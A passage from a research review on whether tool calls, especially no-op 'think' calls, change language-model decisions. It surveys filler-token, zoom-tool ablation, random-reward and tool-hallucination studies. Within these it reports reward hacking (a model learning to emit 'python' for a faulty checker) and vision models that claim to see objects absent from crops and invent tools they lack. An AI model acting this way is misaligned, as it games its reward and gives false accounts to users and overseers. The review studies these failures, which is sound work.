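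Even an empty think call adds some tokens, such as its markers, the tool's name and a stock result, and these could be enough to affect performance. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, counting only to 30 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 56.5%. If an empty call improved a model's decisions, the improvement could therefore come from the added tokens rather than from habits learned from tool use.

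A think call containing real reasoning should usually do better than one filled with dots, because the model can build on what it has written. We can't tell from the filler results how much of the think tool's benefit in Moghe and Chin's puzzle system came from extra tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2, the model used in that system, counting filler raised its multiplication score by 7.3 points but lowered its arithmetic score by 1.8.

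No published study appears to have tested a no-op call with an empty or meaningless argument. In the closest experiment, Brauer and colleagues got Kimi K2.5 to write its own filler with its built-in reasoning suppressed. The model complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the chained equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. But the filler was plain text, with no tool name or result.

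*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a method that researchers could adapt. It lets a model finish its reasoning, replaces the text between the thinking markers with padding of the same length, and recalculates the probability of the decision. Doing this inside a think call would remove the content but keep the format and length. Comparing the result with the same padding in plain text, matched in length like the copied condition described earlier, would show whether the call format adds anything to the effect of the extra tokens.

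## What happens when the model makes the call but gets no useful result?

Researchers can also leave the model's call unchanged and remove or corrupt the result. Some models then answer about as well as before, while others lose most of their accuracy. The effect depends on whether the model needed the result and on what it does when the result looks wrong.

Most of this evidence comes from models that use a tool to zoom into pictures. Unlike a think tool, a zoom tool is meant to return data. The experiments are still relevant to no-op tools because they test whether making a call can help when it returns nothing useful.

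### Calls that crop and zoom

Vision-language models take pictures as well as text, and they often miss small details in a large picture. Suppose the question is what colour a woman's handbag is. A model with a zoom tool writes out its reasoning about where she is, then calls the tool with the coordinates of a rectangle. The software cuts out that rectangle, enlarges it and adds it to the context as a second picture. The model then answers or zooms again.

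The original picture stays in the context, so if the software returns nothing, the model doesn't get the close-up but can still look for the bag in the original. It may also have settled on a colour before it made the call.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced the close-ups that the zoom tool returned with crops from the wrong part of the picture. They tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that had learned to zoom through reinforcement learning, on V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small objects. Accuracy fell by 1.05 points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner, and chance could explain either drop. Inserting mistakes into the models' written reasoning instead lowered accuracy by 13.09 and 8.20 points. This second test is harsher, because a mistake in the text can name a wrong colour, while a wrong crop only fails to show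 the right one. Even so, the small drops in the first test show that the models didn't depend much on the close-ups.

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what such models write after a swap. When the crop did not contain the object in question, DeepEyes still wrote that it saw the object in 98.8% of cases, and Pixel-Reasoner did so in 56.9%. On 88.0% of the questions, DeepEyes stated or clearly implied an answer before the crop arrived, and its final answer matched that one 95.2% of the time. When asked about the colour of a cart, for example, it wrote that the cart was green, picked the matching option and only then zoomed in.

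Liu and colleagues blame the reward, which encouraged models to include zoomed pictures whether or not they showed anything relevant. Zhao and colleagues blame the training questions. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. As it became able to answer more questions without zooming, it lost less by ignoring the crop. Over the same period, its rate of false sightings rose from 51.7% to 100%.

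They then trained a model called FaithTwI on questions where the right close-up improved its answers. Its rate of false sightings was only 2.2%, and on very large pictures it scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without. So a model can learn to use what a call returns. However, the choice of questions may not be the main reason for the low rate of false sightings. Before the reinforcement learning, FaithTwI was also trained on 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed how to recover from a bad zoom. Removing those examples sent the rate back up to 96.3%, while removing the question selection and a related reward raised it only to 7.4%.

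A missing close-up also does little harm on average because few benchmark questions need one. In *R²*, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that could already zoom, on seven benchmarks with and without the tool. Zooming clearly helped on at most 12.44% of the questions in any benchmark. On V*, the model could reliably answer more than 60% of the questions with or without zooming. The tool still raised average accuracy by 6.16 points, so its results were valuable for a minority of questions.

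### Training a model to expect no picture

In most of these tests, the models had been trained with tools that returned relevant pictures and then didn't get one. Any drop in accuracy could therefore come from the unfamiliar situation as well as the lost information. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* avoids this problem with a method called TextCall, which replaces every returned picture with the line "[Image output skipped]" in both training and testing. The model still writes the whole call and still has the original picture.

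The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 conversations, one with the returned pictures and one with the placeholder. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on V* and the average over six benchmarks, including V*. "Untrained" means the model before this extra training.

| Model and setting | V* | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 80.63 | 73.9 |
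| Untrained, agent format | 62.83 | 60.8 |
| Trained with returned pictures | 78.53 | 69.8 |
| Trained with TextCall | 78.01 | 71.2 |

TextCall scored 1.39 points higher than normal training on average and led on four of the six benchmarks. In a smaller experiment with 9,500 conversations, it led by about 4.2 points. Each version was trained only once, so the 1.39-point difference is weak evidence that the pictures did harm, but there is no sign that they were necessary for this training.

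The researchers conclude that the benefit of these tools comes mainly from the call text, which contains the model's reasoning, the coordinates and a description of what to look for. The first two rows of the table suggest a more mundane explanation. In the agent format, where the model gets a tool and works over several turns, the untrained model scored 13 points lower than when it answered directly. TextCall training recovered about 10 of those points. Much of the gain therefore makes up for a loss that came with the agent format, and a model may not need close-ups to learn to work in that format.

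After TextCall training, the model still did worse on average than the untrained model did without any tool. Answering directly, the untrained model scored higher on five of the six benchmarks, including by 11 points on one that tests 3D spatial reasoning. The gap was larger on ChartQA, a separate benchmark of questions about charts, where the untrained model scored 86.36% when answering directly and 47.60% in the agent format. TextCall training raised the agent-format score only to 66.24%.

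One model in the same comparison, DeepEyes V2, did beat direct answering, averaging 75.1% on the six benchmarks after reinforcement learning with real close-ups. This result is a reason not to dismiss the close-ups, but the comparison isn't a fair test of them because DeepEyes V2 had much more training data.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, found a similar loss without any extra training. They described the zoom tool in the prompt but did not let the model run it. These are average accuracies over six benchmarks, in per cent:

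| Model | No tool | Tool described but blocked | Working tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL, which had not trained with this tool, did no better when the tool worked than when it was blocked, so the returned pictures did not offset the loss caused by the format. Qwen3-VL, which had trained with the tool, scored 21.2 points higher with the working tool than with the blocked one, but only 8.2 points higher than with no tool. Ma and colleagues point out that using the blocked condition as the baseline would count recovery from an artificial handicap as a benefit of the tool. Using the broken calculator as the baseline in the experiment by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues could lead to the same mistake, since the model had instructions not to do the arithmetic itself.

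Ma and colleagues also trained both models further with reinforcement learning and tested them during training. They attribute over 70% of the change in accuracy to improvement that also appeared without the tool. When they repeated the training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% in tests without the tool, compared with 63.6% for the version trained with the zoom tool.

### Does the text of the call carry the gain?

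To support their explanation, the TextCall researchers tested how much useful information the call text contains. They took 1,000 questions from the training data and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, answer them from different materials:

| What Gemini received besides the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.2% |
| The original picture | 73.5% |
| The first reasoning and crop code, without the picture | 73.1% |
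| Both | 79.4% |

The call text was about as useful as the picture. But whatever wrote that text had access to the picture, so the reasoning may just describe what was in it. The researchers looked for the final answer in the crop code and found it in only 5 of the 1,000 cases. They did not check the reasoning, where the answer is much more likely to appear, as the example of the green cart shows. The test also used the original picture rather than the returned close-up, so it doesn't compare the call text with the result of the call.

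In a second experiment, the researchers trained four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 9,500 conversations, changing only what the model's turns contained when it made a call. They replaced any code they removed with `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. All four versions received the placeholder instead of a picture.

| Content of the calls | V* | High-resolution pictures | Spatial reasoning (2D) | Average |
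|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and code | 76.96 | 71.50 | 70.93 | 73.13 |
| Reasoning only | 67.02 | 72.12 | 59.81 | 66.32 |
| Code only | 64.92 | 65.50 | 55.08 | 61.83 |
| Neither | 79.06 | 72.62 | 63.21 | 71.63 |

The paper's main text reports the first three rows and concludes that reasoning and code both contribute. The fourth row, from an appendix, is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. If the information in the calls produced the gain, removing all of it should lower scores the most. Instead, the average fell by only 1.5 points, and the empty version did best on two of the three tests.

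The researchers explain that a model trained on empty calls learns nothing from them and falls back on its ability to answer directly. That is plausible, but it weakens their case, because the untrained model averages 75.8% on these three tests when it answers directly. The version trained with full call text scored 73.1%, so it didn't beat direct answering either. The half-empty conversations may have taught the model bad habits, such as choosing a region for no reason and then continuing as if it had seen that region. The 2D spatial test best supports the researchers' view, since empty calls lowered the score there by 7.7 points.

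The fourth version is also closer to an empty no-op call than the filler experiments were. The code does nothing, the reasoning is blank and the result is a fixed line. The untrained model averaged 62.7% on the same three tests in the agent format, so training on empty calls recovered about 9 of the 13 points the model had lost in that format. But the fourth version can't show how an empty call affects an ordinary model, because the training taught the model to write such calls.

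The coordinates seem to matter even less. The researchers shuffled them between training examples, so the calls pointed to the wrong places. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 78.3% after training on correct coordinates, 78.6% after training on shuffled ones and 77.9% after training on reasoning with no coordinates. Across three training runs, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between correct and shuffled coordinates stayed within one point of zero. The researchers suggest that the code cues the model to pick a region before continuing, but the version without coordinates did nearly as well, so such a cue would account for little of the score. These models also answered directly when tested, so the experiment measures the effect of training on the calls rather than the effect of making a call during a decision.

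Some evidence suggests that the content of the calls matters. On 50 jigsaw puzzles with an image-editing tool that returned no image, the best score during training was 66% when the calls described the pieces and 38% when they contained only the action and the option. These peak scores are less reliable than ordinary test scores.

### A habit of calling can outlast its usefulness

The TextCall researchers then trained both 65,000-conversation models with reinforcement learning, using identical settings. Correct answers made up 80% of the reward and correct formatting 20%, and using a tool earned nothing extra. The model that received real pictures had stopped making calls by step 300, and at step 800 it made none on any of the six benchmarks. The TextCall model also stopped for a while around step 200, but by step 800 it was making calls on 75% of questions.

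The researchers describe the first outcome as a collapse, but the model that stopped zooming scored 75.4% on V* and 76.6% on the high-resolution test. If a model can answer directly, learning to skip the extra steps may be sensible. The TextCall model kept making calls that returned nothing, and its average over the six benchmarks fell from 71.2% to 69.3%. Its V* score rose to 81.68%, but it lost almost 17 points on the 3D spatial test.

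Frequent calls are therefore poor evidence that the calls help. With only one run of each kind, the difference between the two models could also be due to chance in training. But at least one model kept calling a tool that returned nothing useful, even though it wasn't rewarded for this.

### Separating the call from its result

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, try to measure the effect of a call apart from the effect of what it returns. They draw a causal graph, in which arrows show what can influence what. *I* is the picture, *Q* the question, *T* the call, *O* the result and *Y* the answer. There are three routes to the answer:

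- (*I*, *Q*) → *Y*: the model answers from the picture and the question.
- *T* → *O* → *Y*: the call returns a close-up, and the close-up affects the answer.
- *T* → *Y*: the call affects the answer whatever comes back.

With a think tool's stock result, any effect of what the model wrote has to take the last route.

Their simplest test keeps the weights the same and changes the prompt. In the tool-free version, they replaced each model's tool instructions with a short request to reason step by step and put the answer in a box, and they switched off the software that runs calls. In another test, they kept the tool but returned a random crop of the same shape each time. The table shows accuracy on V*, in per cent, and the average number of calls per question:

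| Model | Tool-free prompt | Working tool | Random crops | Calls, working → random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 2.1 → 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

A working tool added between 0 and 6.9 points on V*. The range was wider on other benchmarks, from a gain of 21.3 points for Mini-o3 to a loss of 3.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B. These differences combine the effects of the tool list, the instructions, the calls and the pictures, so they can't show which of these produced the benefit.

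For that, Wang and colleagues interrupt the model at a call. Just before the call, they add the tag that opens an answer and read the probability of each option. They then calculate the gap

*g* = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option),

which runs from −1 to 1. They take the same reading after the call and the real crop, and again after the same call and a random crop, averaged over three random crops. The Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is

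VEG = (*g*_real − *g*_before) − (*g*_random − *g*_before) = *g*_real − *g*_random.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 before the call, 0.7 after the real crop and 0.4 after a random one. The model has moved 0.5 towards the right answer, but 0.2 of that happened without any relevant picture, so the VEG is 0.3. On V*, the average movements were:

| Model | With the real crop | With a random crop | VEG |
|---|---|---|---|
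| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

In DeepEyes, 87% of the movement towards the right answer also occurred with a random crop, compared with almost none in Qwen3-VL-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute the movement with a random crop to the call itself, so DeepEyes is their main example of *T* → *Y*.

That interpretation goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. A random crop is still a picture, with its own tokens and turn markers, so the change could come from extra computation as well as from a trained habit. The measurement before the call may also be unusually low, because it forces the model to answer when it was about to do something else. Returning a text placeholder instead of the crop, or replacing the call with plain text of the same length, would help separate these possibilities.

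DeepEyes' shift towards the right answer after a call also did not improve its final accuracy, which was 83.3% with or without the tool. A change in probabilities partway through a reply is therefore not enough to show that the call changed the decision.

Qwen3-VL-8B's figure of 0.001 is also an average, so movements in opposite directions could cancel out. The result of the call clearly affects this model, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. In 64% of its calls, the gap was already above 0.95, which left hardly any room to move. In the other calls, the real crop was worth 0.55 more than a random one. On questions that Qwen eventually got wrong, the VEG averaged −0.20, so the real crops tended to make things worse.

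Wang and colleagues also sort the models' attempts into four groups: those with no call, those where the crops made no difference, those where the crops helped but the model called too often, and "calibrated" ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the calibrated group made up 20.9% of attempts on V* and contributed 7.6 points, more than the net gain of 6.9. They conclude that a small share of attempts produces nearly all of the benefit. This is partly because an attempt counts as calibrated only if at least one crop moved the model towards the correct answer, so the group is bound to contain many successes.

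### Why a wrong picture can be worse than none

Random crops lowered Mini-o3's score on V* by 64.2 points and slightly raised DeepEyes's. A greater need for close-ups can't explain most of the difference between the models, because Mini-o3 scored 82.3% without the tool and 87.8% with it, a gain of only 5.5 points.

Mini-o3 loses accuracy because it keeps trying again when it gets the wrong picture. In one example, the question asks what a glove is made of, and the software returns a random part of the picture. Mini-o3 writes that it seems to have missed the glove and tries a different rectangle. The next crop is also random, so trying again doesn't help. Its average rose from 2.1 calls per question to 9.1, and it reached the limit of 12 calls in 84.8% of attempts. Attempts that ended without an answer counted as wrong.

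When DeepEyes got pure visual noise for the same question, it wrote that the glove was indeed smooth and pliable and answered "rubber", as it had already suggested before zooming. Its accuracy holds up when results are bad because it largely ignores them. Thyme was also unaffected, because it made a call on only about one question in ten.

To measure how much of the accuracy loss came from running out of calls, Wang and colleagues told the models to answer once they reached the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy with random crops rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, so unfinished attempts explain about 43 of its 61 lost points. Mini-o3's accuracy rose only from 23.6% to 36.6%. Wang and colleagues say the remaining drop is consistent with the loss of useful evidence, but that other reactions may contribute. For Mini-o3, those other reactions must account for most of the remaining drop, since its score was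 still 46 points below its score with no tool. Having a context full of irrelevant pictures seems to have made its answers much worse.

A tool call that obviously fails can do less harm than one that returns a plausible but wrong result. When the software returned black images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, about twice its score with random crops. In the glove example, it attributed the blank image to a technical issue and answered from the original picture. But Mini-o3 did even worse with black images than with random crops, scoring 13.6%, and retried just as often.

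DeepEyes and Mini-o3 both started out as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the same call with the same missing result can be harmless in one and disastrous in the other. This difference must come from later training or from the way each model is set up to run.

### How much of this applies to text-only no-op tools?

Mini-o3's collapse is the finding least likely to carry over to think tools. The model kept calling because it got back something other than what it had requested. A think tool is not described as returning an answer, so its stock result gives the model no reason to call again. A developer might well cause the same loop by returning an error message or by describing the tool as one that returns an answer.

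TextCall is a closer match, since the model gets the same uninformative line after every call and has learned to expect it. But a crop call mostly points to something outside the text, and the useful information is supposed to arrive afterwards, whereas the useful part of a think call is the reasoning, which is complete before the software responds. Evidence that a model can do without close-ups therefore doesn't show that it could do without the reasoning in its think calls. Liu and colleagues found that mistakes in the written reasoning did much more damage than wrong pictures, which suggests that the model does rely on that reasoning.

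Any drop in score caused by the agent format matters most when the think tool is the only tool. If a model answers maths questions in plain text and a researcher gives it a think tool, the tool list and the extra turns may lower its score, apart from any gain from the thoughts. The researcher should therefore compare the result with direct answering as well as with a version in which the tool is blocked. In τ-bench, the agent already works with a list of tools, so adding one more does little further harm to its score.

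The DeepEyes result makes it plausible that a call could shift a text model's decision whatever it returns. The Qwen3-VL-8B result shows that a capable tool user need not behave this way, at least on average. Neither result is enough to predict how a large model would choose between cancelling an order and asking the customer first. Wang and colleagues tested only open models with about four to eight billion parameters, used only cropping and zooming, and do not claim that the pattern extends to other tools.

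Their measurement method would transfer more easily than their numbers. Swapping one stock result for another would be pointless with a think tool, but a researcher could use the method in the copied condition described earlier to compare the probabilities of "cancel" and "ask" after the call and after the copy. This would avoid the random variation that comes from sampling whole replies, but it would require a model whose token probabilities are available.

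## Does training on tool-call formats change the model once the format is removed?

Training on tool-call formats can change a model's behavior even after the format is removed. When researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to think and then call tools, it began to invent tools in most conversations where none were available. Other learned behaviors depend on the exact format, and a missing line break can make them disappear. Most of this evidence comes from real tools, unexecuted code and chat templates, so it applies only indirectly to think tools.

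### How training ties behaviour to a format

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each token in the training examples more probable given the tokens before it. If the examples always show the model checking a shop's rules just after the marker that opens a tool call, the model may learn to check the rules in general or only after that marker. Either behaviour makes the examples more probable, so the training does not favour the general one.

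Reinforcement learning has a similar ambiguity. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of four attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempts score +1 and the failures −1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every token in an attempt gets the same score. The marker that opens a call therefore gets as much credit as the calculation that produced the answer. If attempts with calls succeed more often for any reason, training makes calls more common.

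*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty rewards, describes an extreme case in which a checker for arithmetic problems mistakenly rewarded responses that contained the word "python". The model learned to produce the word instead of solving the problem, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

Reinforcement learning may change only a few of a model's token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced a base model's tokens with those of its trained version wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in maths accuracy. Opening a tool call could be one of those few choices, but inserting stock words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the tokens substituted later in the answer.

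### Train both ways, test both ways

Format stripping means taking away the tool list or call format at inference while keeping the weights the same. To learn what the training taught, a researcher also needs a model that trained without the format. Two copies could train on the same problems, one with think calls and one with plain-text reasoning, and then take the test in both formats. With invented scores, the results might be:

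| | Tested with think calls | Tested in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with think calls | 80% | 70% |
| Trained in plain text | 65% | 70% |

In this example, practice with think calls adds 15 points when the model can make those calls and none in plain text. If the first copy had scored 78% in plain text, its training would have taught it something that remained after the format was removed. The researcher should also test the original model, because both kinds of training might have raised or lowered its score.

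The zoom-tool experiments described earlier cover different parts of this table. TextCall covers training and testing with calls. Wang, Peng and colleagues also tested without calls, using a tool-free prompt, but did not train a model without them. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL both with and without the tool, and training with it gave no visible advantage in tests without it.

### Python that nobody runs

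Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, often writes programs that nobody runs. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found Python in 65.0% of the model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program, made up the line "output: 10.816653826391969" and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Like the text of a think call, the program can help only by being in the model's context.

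Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, Shao and colleagues give 28.0% in their introduction and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% fits the model's overall score of 49.4%, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4.

They then trained the model with GRPO and varied what earned a reward:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
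| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose as high as 95.6%. Averaged over several kinds of reward, 58.3% of the gain came from problems the model answered in words before training and with code afterwards. With correct rewards, the use of code rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

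Two further experiments support the idea that the code itself helped. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Changing the first sentence therefore gave much of the same gain as random rewards, without changing the weights. When they rewarded only answers without the word "python", the reward for boxed answers stopped helping. But the rewards for correct answers and for particular wrong answers still raised MATH-500 scores, so code was only part of the explanation.

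The model could write code during both training and testing in the main experiments, so these experiments do not show how well the trained model would reason if it had to work in words.

Training with correct rewards made another model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, write code less often. Before training, it used code in 92.2% of its answers and got 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of its answers in words. Problems on which it switched from code to words accounted for 93.9% of the average gain. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct never wrote code on these problems, and forcing it to start with the Python sentence lowered its score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

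Reinforcement learning therefore does not favour code in general. A model that reasons badly in think calls could learn to stop making them, as one model with a zoom tool stopped zooming.

### Why would random rewards help?

A coin toss gives no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far a training update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.65 can rise to 0.78, but a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. The limit therefore allows larger increases for behavior that is already common, and this model already often wrote code. When they removed clipping, neither code use nor accuracy rose reliably.

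Chen and colleagues argue that this bias is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's output more predictable, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so a habit specific to Qwen2.5-Math can't fully explain the gains.

Alternatively, the model may have already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, the rate was zero for both. When they trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved its performance, but random rewards did not.

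Contamination may also contribute to the Python results. Shao and colleagues suspect that the model saw many solutions with code during pre-training, and they found that it stopped writing code when they retold a familiar problem as a different story. So the Python sentence might help the model calculate, or it might help the model recall a solution it had seen written as code.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorization as the explanation and traces it to particular layers of the model. However, its method treats any question that went from wrong to right during training as one the model had seen before, which assumes much of what the paper needs to prove.

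The third explanation is that random rewards bring out abilities the model already has. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, used logic tasks with no sign of contamination. On one set, Operation, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.4% to 69.2%. This is good evidence that contamination isn't necessary for these gains.

Existing ability is harder to define. On another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen started higher, at 45.2%, but random rewards lowered its score to 32.7%. Wu, Wang and colleagues measure ability by whether any of several attempts succeeds, which may explain the difference, but a model's ordinary score doesn't predict whether it will benefit.

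The instructions around a problem may affect training even when the problem is nonsense. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether a maths instruction accompanied the string. According to the paper, the instruction and template markers can still draw out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce. A tool schema could plausibly do the same, although the experiment didn't include one.

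Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. They also found that 44 of the 46 training studies they surveyed used a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues warn in the revised version of their paper that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

### Unfamiliar templates and missing line breaks

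Some of the gain may just be the model recovering performance it lost to an unfamiliar format. Chat software wraps each message in a template, a fixed arrangement of markers and instructions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that, before any reinforcement learning, Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer a question, instead of continuing the text, when it came in a suitable template. Qwen2.5 base models did best without a template, answering every question.

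Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the scores of its base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template. TextCall training likewise reversed most of the drop in score that the agent format had caused.

A test can completely miss a model's habit of calling tools if its format differs from the training format by a single line break. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) measured how likely two small Spanish-language security models were to write the marker that opens a tool call. In the smaller model, with 662 million parameters, the average probability was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at the very start of a reply and 0.99998 after a line break. Some of the training examples had a line break at the start of the reply, and the model had learned to expect it.

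Training the larger model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, on ordinary prose reduced the average probability of the marker from 0.432 to less than one in a million over 12,000 steps. The model had stopped writing valid calls by step 2,000. The ability it lost was probably reciting memorized examples, since all three of its valid calls at the start were exact copies of training data.

A few hours of fine-tuning on a varied set of examples raised the probability above 0.99. The numbers that represent the marker barely changed, so the repair happened elsewhere in the network. The repaired model could also write calls with names and addresses not seen in training.

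Neither model learned much about when a call was appropriate. On prompts that mentioned a security flaw or a shell command but needed no call, the smaller model answered without one only 9% of the time and the repaired model 17%. The models are tiny, and several measurements rest on about five examples, but the results show that a model can learn to make calls without learning when they are needed.

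### A newer model with a more rigid habit

Large models can also develop a bias toward a particular tool schema. In July 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher investigated failures in Pi, a coding agent whose edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. He reports in *Better Models* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields such as "requireUnique" to these entries, which made Pi reject the call. Older Claude models did not add such fields.

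Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when continuing one user's session. Removing earlier thinking from the conversation halved the failure rate, and a strict mode that enforces the schema eliminated the failures. A simple new request to edit a file did not reproduce them.

Ronacher suspects Anthropic trained the newer models with Claude Code, its own coding agent, or something close to it. Claude Code's edit tool has a flat list of fields, including an optional one, and silently discards any fields it doesn't recognize. A model could therefore add a stray field in training and still earn the reward. This explanation fits the errors, but Anthropic does not publish the training details that would confirm it.

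If he is right, these models were trained on one call format and performed poorly with another. In the invalid calls he inspected, though, they still decided on the correct edit. The old and new texts were exactly right, and only the extra fields were wrong.

### Calling tools that are not there

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) come closer to the two-by-two test in *The Reasoning Trap*. They gave models 296 requests that required a tool the models didn't have. A model should say that it can't help, but it might invent a tool and make up the result. In one version, the prompt listed no tools, and in another, it listed a single irrelevant one.

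Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning on tool tasks, with and without a thinking step before each call. The first two results columns show the percentage of the time that the models invented or misused a tool. The last column shows their average reward on the tool tasks used in training.

| Training | No tools listed | Irrelevant tool listed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
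| Tool calls without thinking | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Thinking, then tool calls | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

The column with no tools listed shows how the models behave once the format is removed. The model trained to think and call tools still acted as if it had tools, and explicitly telling it not to use tools that weren't provided lowered the rate of this behavior only to 87.5%. Its scores on general instruction-following tests fell by less than three points, so it had not simply stopped following instructions.

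However, in the version with no tools listed, the user's request still named the missing tool, which may have encouraged the model to call it. A prompt that never mentioned tools would be a cleaner test.

To train a model without the tool-call format, Yin and colleagues used school maths problems with no tools. The model still became more likely to invent tools in both versions of the test. They conclude that the main cause is strengthening a model's reasoning, rather than practice with tool calls.

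The maths result supports that conclusion, but the comparison in the table is less clear. The model with the thinking step also learned its tool tasks far better, so it may have invented more tools because its training had more effect overall.

Built-in thinking can be switched on and off without changing the weights, so comparing the two settings gives another clue. Thinking made Qwen3-8B more likely to make a bad call, but mainly when the prompt listed a tool. With an irrelevant tool listed, its rate of bad calls rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. With no tools listed, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more requests out of 296.

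Yin and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations before and after the maths training, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score stayed above 0.9 in every layer on maths problems, but fell below 0.75 in some early and middle layers on the tool requests. So the training, which included no tool calls, changed how the model processed tool requests more than how it processed the maths it had practised.

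Those changes might not have caused the model to invent tools. A probe of the late layers could tell correct responses from invented ones with only about 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a complete causal explanation.

### Does alignment training carry over?

AI companies also train models to behave well, and they need that behaviour to hold in formats that the training did not include. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell almost to zero in a test where they had to make the choice themselves in fictional dilemmas, so the lesson was not limited to the form of the training examples.

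When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on cases resembling a test, scores on that test improved, but separate audits showed no benefit. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, did help. The content of training examples may therefore matter more than how closely their format matches the later situation.

Jack Lindsey, writing for another Anthropic team, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which show only that good transfer is possible with the right examples. Neither account isolates the effect of a tool-call format, because the situations also differed in content and in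 the role the model had to play.

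## Is the decision already made before the call is written?

The decision is sometimes largely made before the call is written. In several open models, a simple classifier can often predict whether the model will call a tool before the model writes any reasoning. But the decision can still change. When researchers edit the reasoning, models often act on the edited version, especially on tasks they can't do without writing out the steps.

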